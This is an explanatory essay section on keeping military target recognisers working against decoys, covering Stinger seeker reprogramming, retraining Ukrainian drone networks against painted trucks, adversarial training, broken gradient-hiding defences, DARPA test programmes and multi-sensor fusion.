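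### A Stinger that takes new software

The shoulder-fired American Stinger went through both kinds of repair in about a decade. In 1977 General Dynamics began full-scale development of Stinger-POST, a version with the infrared and ultraviolet seeker described earlier. This hardware fix depended on an ultraviolet detector that was hard to make. *Stinger POST Air Defense Missile* (1983), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned that manufacturers might not be able to make enough of them for a high rate of production.

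The Army also wanted a reprogrammable microprocessor, a small computer in the missile whose instructions it could replace. Its training command recommended starting work in fiscal year 1983, but funding problems delayed the start to fiscal year 1985. GAO calculated that Stinger-POST would be two or three years into high-rate production by the time the new computer was ready, with about 45 per cent of the missiles already under contract. It urged the Army to reconsider.

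That gap affected few missiles. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, development of the reprogrammable version began in 1984 and production switched to it in September 1987. By then, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), factories had made almost 600 Stinger-POSTs. They had also made more than 15,000 basic Stingers, which no software update could help. Production switched about five years after the start date that the training command had proposed, and deliveries began only in 1989.

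After that, the Army could change how the missile rejected flares without rebuilding it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army asks Raytheon to build and upgrade FIM-92 infrared-guided short-range Stinger* explains that the missile loads new software from read-only memory, a chip that keeps its contents without power.

To write an update, engineers still needed a sample of the new decoy, as the AIM-9P test had shown. They then had to find something the seeker already measured that differed between the decoy and an aircraft, turn that difference into a rule, and test the rule on aircraft, because a stricter rule may reject real targets. Getting the sample could be the slowest part. The US Air Force obtained its Soviet flare dispenser only because the aircraft carrying it had been shot down. Programme histories give dates for the missiles but seldom for individual software releases, so it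 is hard to say how long an update took.

Software also could not give the seeker a new kind of measurement. An engineer who can only move a threshold faces the limit in the earlier example, where even the best threshold left both error rates at 31 per cent. The reprogrammable Stinger could do better, because its computer received two bands and a scan of the scene, which a new rule could combine differently. But a later upgrade, which the Army received between 1996 and 2005, needed a new roll sensor, a battery and an improved computer as well as new software.

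### From a missed truck to a new network

A drone's owner goes through similar steps, except that a training algorithm finds the rule. The owner has to notice that the network is failing, collect and label pictures of what fooled it, retrain it, check that it still recognises the old targets, and load the new version.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND estimated how long it might take to repair a beaten recogniser. They started from a lesson they drew from the Second World War, that an army must quickly notice when a device has been beaten, withdraw it and replace it. They expect armies that use AI to fail often too, and the side that reacts faster to have the advantage.

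The nearest thing to a timed example of retraining is in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an American research institute's study of the war up to about the end of 2024. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, Zvook's engineers need about a week to collect enough recordings to train on, and then update all the listening stations remotely.

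| Step | Estimate by Zhang and colleagues | Ukrainian figure from CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | Highly variable | – |
| Developing a fix | Days to weeks | About a week to collect sounds of a new threat |
| Loading new software | Hours | Remote update to all stations |
| Training personnel | Weeks | 30 minutes to one day, to learn a drone with autonomous functions |

The first row has no number because, according to Zhang and colleagues, the time depends on luck, on how often people spot-check the system and on whether it produces statistical alerts. It also depends on the kind of error. When a drone attacks a dummy, its operator may well see the mistake, and the pictures of the dummy can go straight into the training data, but when the software overlooks a painted truck, nothing on the screen shows the error.

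Suppose the software normally misses one truck in ten, and an analyst rechecks video of 20 trucks and raises an alarm if it missed five or more. Chance alone would cause an alarm about 4 per cent of the time. If all the trucks have new paint that makes the software miss half of them, the alarm is almost certain. But if only one truck in ten has the paint, the overall miss rate rises from 10 to 14 per cent, and the analyst raises the alarm only 14 per cent of the time. Sorting the misses by the trucks' appearance would reveal the problem much sooner. This was easy with the zebra trucks, because photographs of them were on social media within days, but a subtler change might go unnoticed for months.

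Retraining also needs images, and Ukraine has an enormous supply. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reports that in March 2026 Ukraine gave allied governments and companies access to more than two million hours of combat drone footage, and that it adds more than five terabytes a day. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies training AI models using Brave1 Dataroom data*, published by Ukrinform, describes another platform that offers millions of labelled frames from combat missions.

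Very little of this would help with a new paint scheme, since footage from before the paint appeared cannot contain it. Humphreys estimates that retraining against the stripes would take thousands of images. Collecting thousands of varied images could take hundreds of sightings, because a drone that films a truck for ten seconds at 30 frames a second collects 300 nearly identical pictures. Zvook has an easier task, because its microphones stay in place and the drones fly past them in large numbers.

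The owner can save time by drawing stripes on old pictures of plain trucks. Zhang and colleagues similarly retrained their radar detector on images with simulated reflectors. The method works even before the enemy has painted anything, if the owner guesses the pattern correctly. But simulated paint may differ from real paint in ways that affect a network, so testing still requires some real pictures.

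Retraining may be quick. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, which run on cheap chips and can be updated often. A network trained only on the new pictures tends to lose what it learned from the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Engineers usually avoid it by training on a mix of old and new pictures and then testing on both. The radar detector's recovery from 32 to 56 per cent was measured on vehicles with reflectors. An army would also want the new score for bare vehicles and a count of false alarms in scenes without vehicles.

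In 2026 Ukrainian users described fast updates, but mostly to parts of the drone other than the recogniser. The Azov officer told Altman that everything from navigation to control systems can change within three months, and that a radio frequency that works today may be jammed in a month. Azov tested its longer-range drones for about a month before using them in combat, and the officer wants every unit to have its own laboratory for modifying drones. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports that new technology can go from idea to real-world testing within weeks. None of these figures covers retraining a vision network against new paint, so the RAND estimate of days to weeks remains plausible but untested.

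The officer also said that Azov knew roughly which countermeasures the Russians were working on and already had answers to them. If so, Azov can skip most of the waiting, just as a seeker designer could after correctly guessing the enemy's next flare. Russian engineers can speed up too. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that the Russian defence ministry has set up a service to share combat drone data with developers.

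### Training against the attack beforehand

Adversarial training tries to make the repair before the enemy attacks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two sides:

choose θ to minimise the average of [ the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) for any δ no bigger than ε ]

Here θ stands for the network's internal numbers, x for a picture, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change to the picture. The loss measures how wrong the network is. The attacker picks the δ within the limit ε that makes the loss largest, and the owner adjusts θ to make that largest loss as small as possible. In practice, each training step generates altered pictures by attacking the current network, then updates the network on them. If each attack uses seven gradient steps, training takes about eight times the usual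 computation.

One test of adversarial training used the CIFAR-10 photographs and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary network correctly named 95 per cent of unaltered pictures and less than 4 per cent of attacked ones. After adversarial training, a network of the same design correctly named 87 per cent of unaltered pictures and 46 per cent of attacked ones.

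Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used much more computation and many artificially generated training pictures to reach about 74 per cent accuracy under attack and 94 per cent without it. They projected that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent with further scaling. People would do about as well, because some attacked pictures no longer show what their labels say.

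Those scores apply only to changes of the size and kind used in the test. Stripes alter most of a truck's visible surface, and by much more than 8 steps in 255. An owner can instead train against stripes, or against patches as *ARMOR* did, but must first decide which changes the enemy is likely to make. The AIM-9P's engineers made the same kind of decision when they designed the missile to resist American flares.

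### Defences that fell to a second look

Adversarial training is expensive, and between 2017 and 2020 researchers published many cheaper defences with impressive scores. Most of the scores did not last.

Some of these defences worked by hiding the gradient. For example, a program might round every pixel to one of a few levels before passing the picture to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the standard attack has no direction to follow. But the network behind the rounding step is as easy to fool as before. An attacker can keep the rounding when computing the network's output and leave it out when computing the gradient. If the defence instead changes the picture at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random versions.

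In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year, all of which were supposed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, a problem they called obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks beat six of these completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on hiding the gradient.

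Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences and defeated all of them, although most of the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single attack defeated all thirteen, because each defence had its own weakness, which could be found only by studying that defence.

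The defence in the RAND experiment with shuffled pixels depends entirely on keeping the fixed rearrangement secret, because it does not hide the gradient from someone who knows how the pixels were rearranged.

DARPA tried to make this kind of testing routine through Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme announced in 2019 that funded research on defences and ways to evaluate them. Its public products were mostly tools. Armory is a test bed that runs standard and adaptive attacks against a defence, and GARD also supported IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, contributed APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. In 2024 DARPA began passing these tools to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The tools make weak defences easier to identify, but the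 programme did not produce a general defence against deception.

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), announced in 2025, extends testing from networks to whole weapons. It plans to build a permanent team that will attack AI-equipped battlefield systems with physical tricks, adversarial examples, hacking and electronic warfare. Such a team could beat a recogniser, as the Marines beat the person detector, and then try again after engineers had retrained it. The announcement only states an intention, and the programme's value will depend on whether the engineers get to respond and the team gets to attack again.

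### Two sensors, or three

An owner can also add a sensor that the enemy's trick does not work on. Zhang and colleagues recommend this more strongly than any change to the network. In their example, an army searches for a valuable object with a camera, an imaging radar and equipment that listens to radio traffic. A printed patch that fools the camera does not affect the other two.

How much using several sensors helps depends on how the software combines their answers. Suppose three sensors each miss a real target 20 per cent of the time and give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent.

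| Rule | Real targets missed | False alarms | Targets missed if the enemy blinds one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 20% | 5% | 100% |
| At least two of three must agree | 10.4% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Any one of three is enough | 0.8% | 14.3% | 4% |

A recogniser that requires two sensors to agree is harder to fool with decoys, but easier to hide from, than one that accepts a detection from any single sensor. An enemy who learns which rule is in use can choose decoys or concealment to suit it. If any one sensor is enough, a dummy only has to fool the easiest one.

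The table's weak assumption is that sensors fail independently. Zhang and colleagues cite as a warning a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The car had radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. A pedestrian with a bicycle outside a crossing was an unusual case for more than one sensor at once, and a majority vote would have failed too.

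A patch or a coat of stripes that makes a detector flicker between labels could also disrupt a drone's tracker if the designer repeated Uber's mistake of discarding an object's history when its label changed. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a running record of each object regardless of its label and matching new detections to it. Uber later changed its software along these lines.

Sensors can also work in sequence. CSIS reports that many Ukrainian radars stay off until Zvook's microphones raise an alert, because a radar that transmits attracts attacks. As a result, a missile that the microphones miss may get past a radar that would have detected it.

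For trucks, the obvious second sensor is a thermal camera. UNITED24 Media, citing Defense Express, notes that the pattern of the paint would not affect such a camera. The engine stays hot under any colour. Thermal cameras can also expose a cheap dummy by showing whether a vehicle has run recently. But a truck parked overnight has a cold engine, and Nick Reynolds, in remarks to France 24 posted by the Royal United Services Institute, raised the possibility that the paint itself might reduce the heat signature. Some of Russia's inflatable dummies also already imitate heat.

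Flare makers have already responded to one such combination with spectrally matched flares, which imitate both bands of a two-band seeker, though with a trade-off. In Glover's masking trials, the seeker's weakness was the way it combined its bands. Adding a sensor therefore makes deception harder but not impossible, and the rule that combines the sensors can also be attacked.

Weight and money limit the method as well. A reconnaissance aircraft can carry several sensors, but every extra camera adds to the cost of a polystyrene drone that flies once. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that needs only one camera. The software enlarges and shrinks each picture and runs a detector at every size, so a patch would have to fool the detector at all of them. This should help more against finely detailed patches than against a truck that is the wrong colour.

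### What a patch buys

Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The attacker needs too much knowledge, printed patches stop working at a distance, and simpler tricks are cheaper. Once the recogniser's owner discovers an attack, retraining on examples of it is often trivial, so an attacker can expect to use it only once.

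Their tests on sound support the point about plainer tricks. A program that identifies speakers from Mandarin recordings was right 82 per cent of the time. A carefully computed adversarial change reduced this to 70 per cent, adding static to 56, and lowering the sampling rate by 10 per cent, which a listener would not notice, to 32. The comparison slightly favours the crude changes, because the adversarial attack was designed to fool programs that transcribe speech. A simple statistical comparison clearly separated the recordings with static or a lower sampling rate from normal speech, but separated the adversarial ones much less clearly, so an owner would probably notice the most damaging tricks first.

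Russia also defends against the Hornet in ways that retraining its recognition network would not counter. The Azov officer told Altman that the Russians were hanging nets over roads far behind the front and posting men with shotguns every 50 metres along critical ones.

But the zebra trucks don't fit neatly into this judgement. Painting stripes on a truck doesn't require calculating a gradient, so by the RAND definition the paint is ordinary camouflage. Yet it is aimed at a weakness that comes from the recogniser's training, and a person can still see the truck easily. An army could accept that adversarial patches are impractical and still lose targets because of hand-painted stripes.

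Humphreys took the opposing view, describing to RFE/RL an endless cycle of repainting and retraining. He and Zhang and colleagues agree that a particular pattern is easy to patch. They leave open how much of the time the recogniser is beaten, which depends on how fast the enemy repaints and how fast the owner responds. Suppose the owner takes 2 days to notice a new pattern, 10 to collect pictures and retrain, and 1 to load the update. The network is then out of date 14 per cent of the time if the enemy repaints every 90 days, and 43 per cent if it repaints every 30 days. If noticing takes 20 days instead of 2, the response takes at least 30 days even if the update loads instantly, so repainting every 30 days keeps the network permanently out of date.

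Zhang and colleagues doubt that an enemy would keep repainting a patch the size of a football field if the owner could detect it within a few days. That seems right for a patch that large, but painting a truck takes a few litres of paint and an afternoon, so an enemy could repaint one many more times.

An owner who keeps every old pattern in the training set can prevent the enemy from reusing one, which the spam filter in Dalvi's simulation failed to do. Adversarial training has also improved steadily, with accuracy under attacks designed to break it rising from 46 to 74 per cent in seven years. But the enemy needs only one new pattern that is missing from the training set.

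The wartime lesson was to withdraw a beaten recogniser quickly, without waiting for the repair. Azov can do that without grounding its drones, because an operator normally decides whether to strike and can go back to searching the video by eye. A drone that has lost its radio link, or never had one, will keep using the network it took off with.
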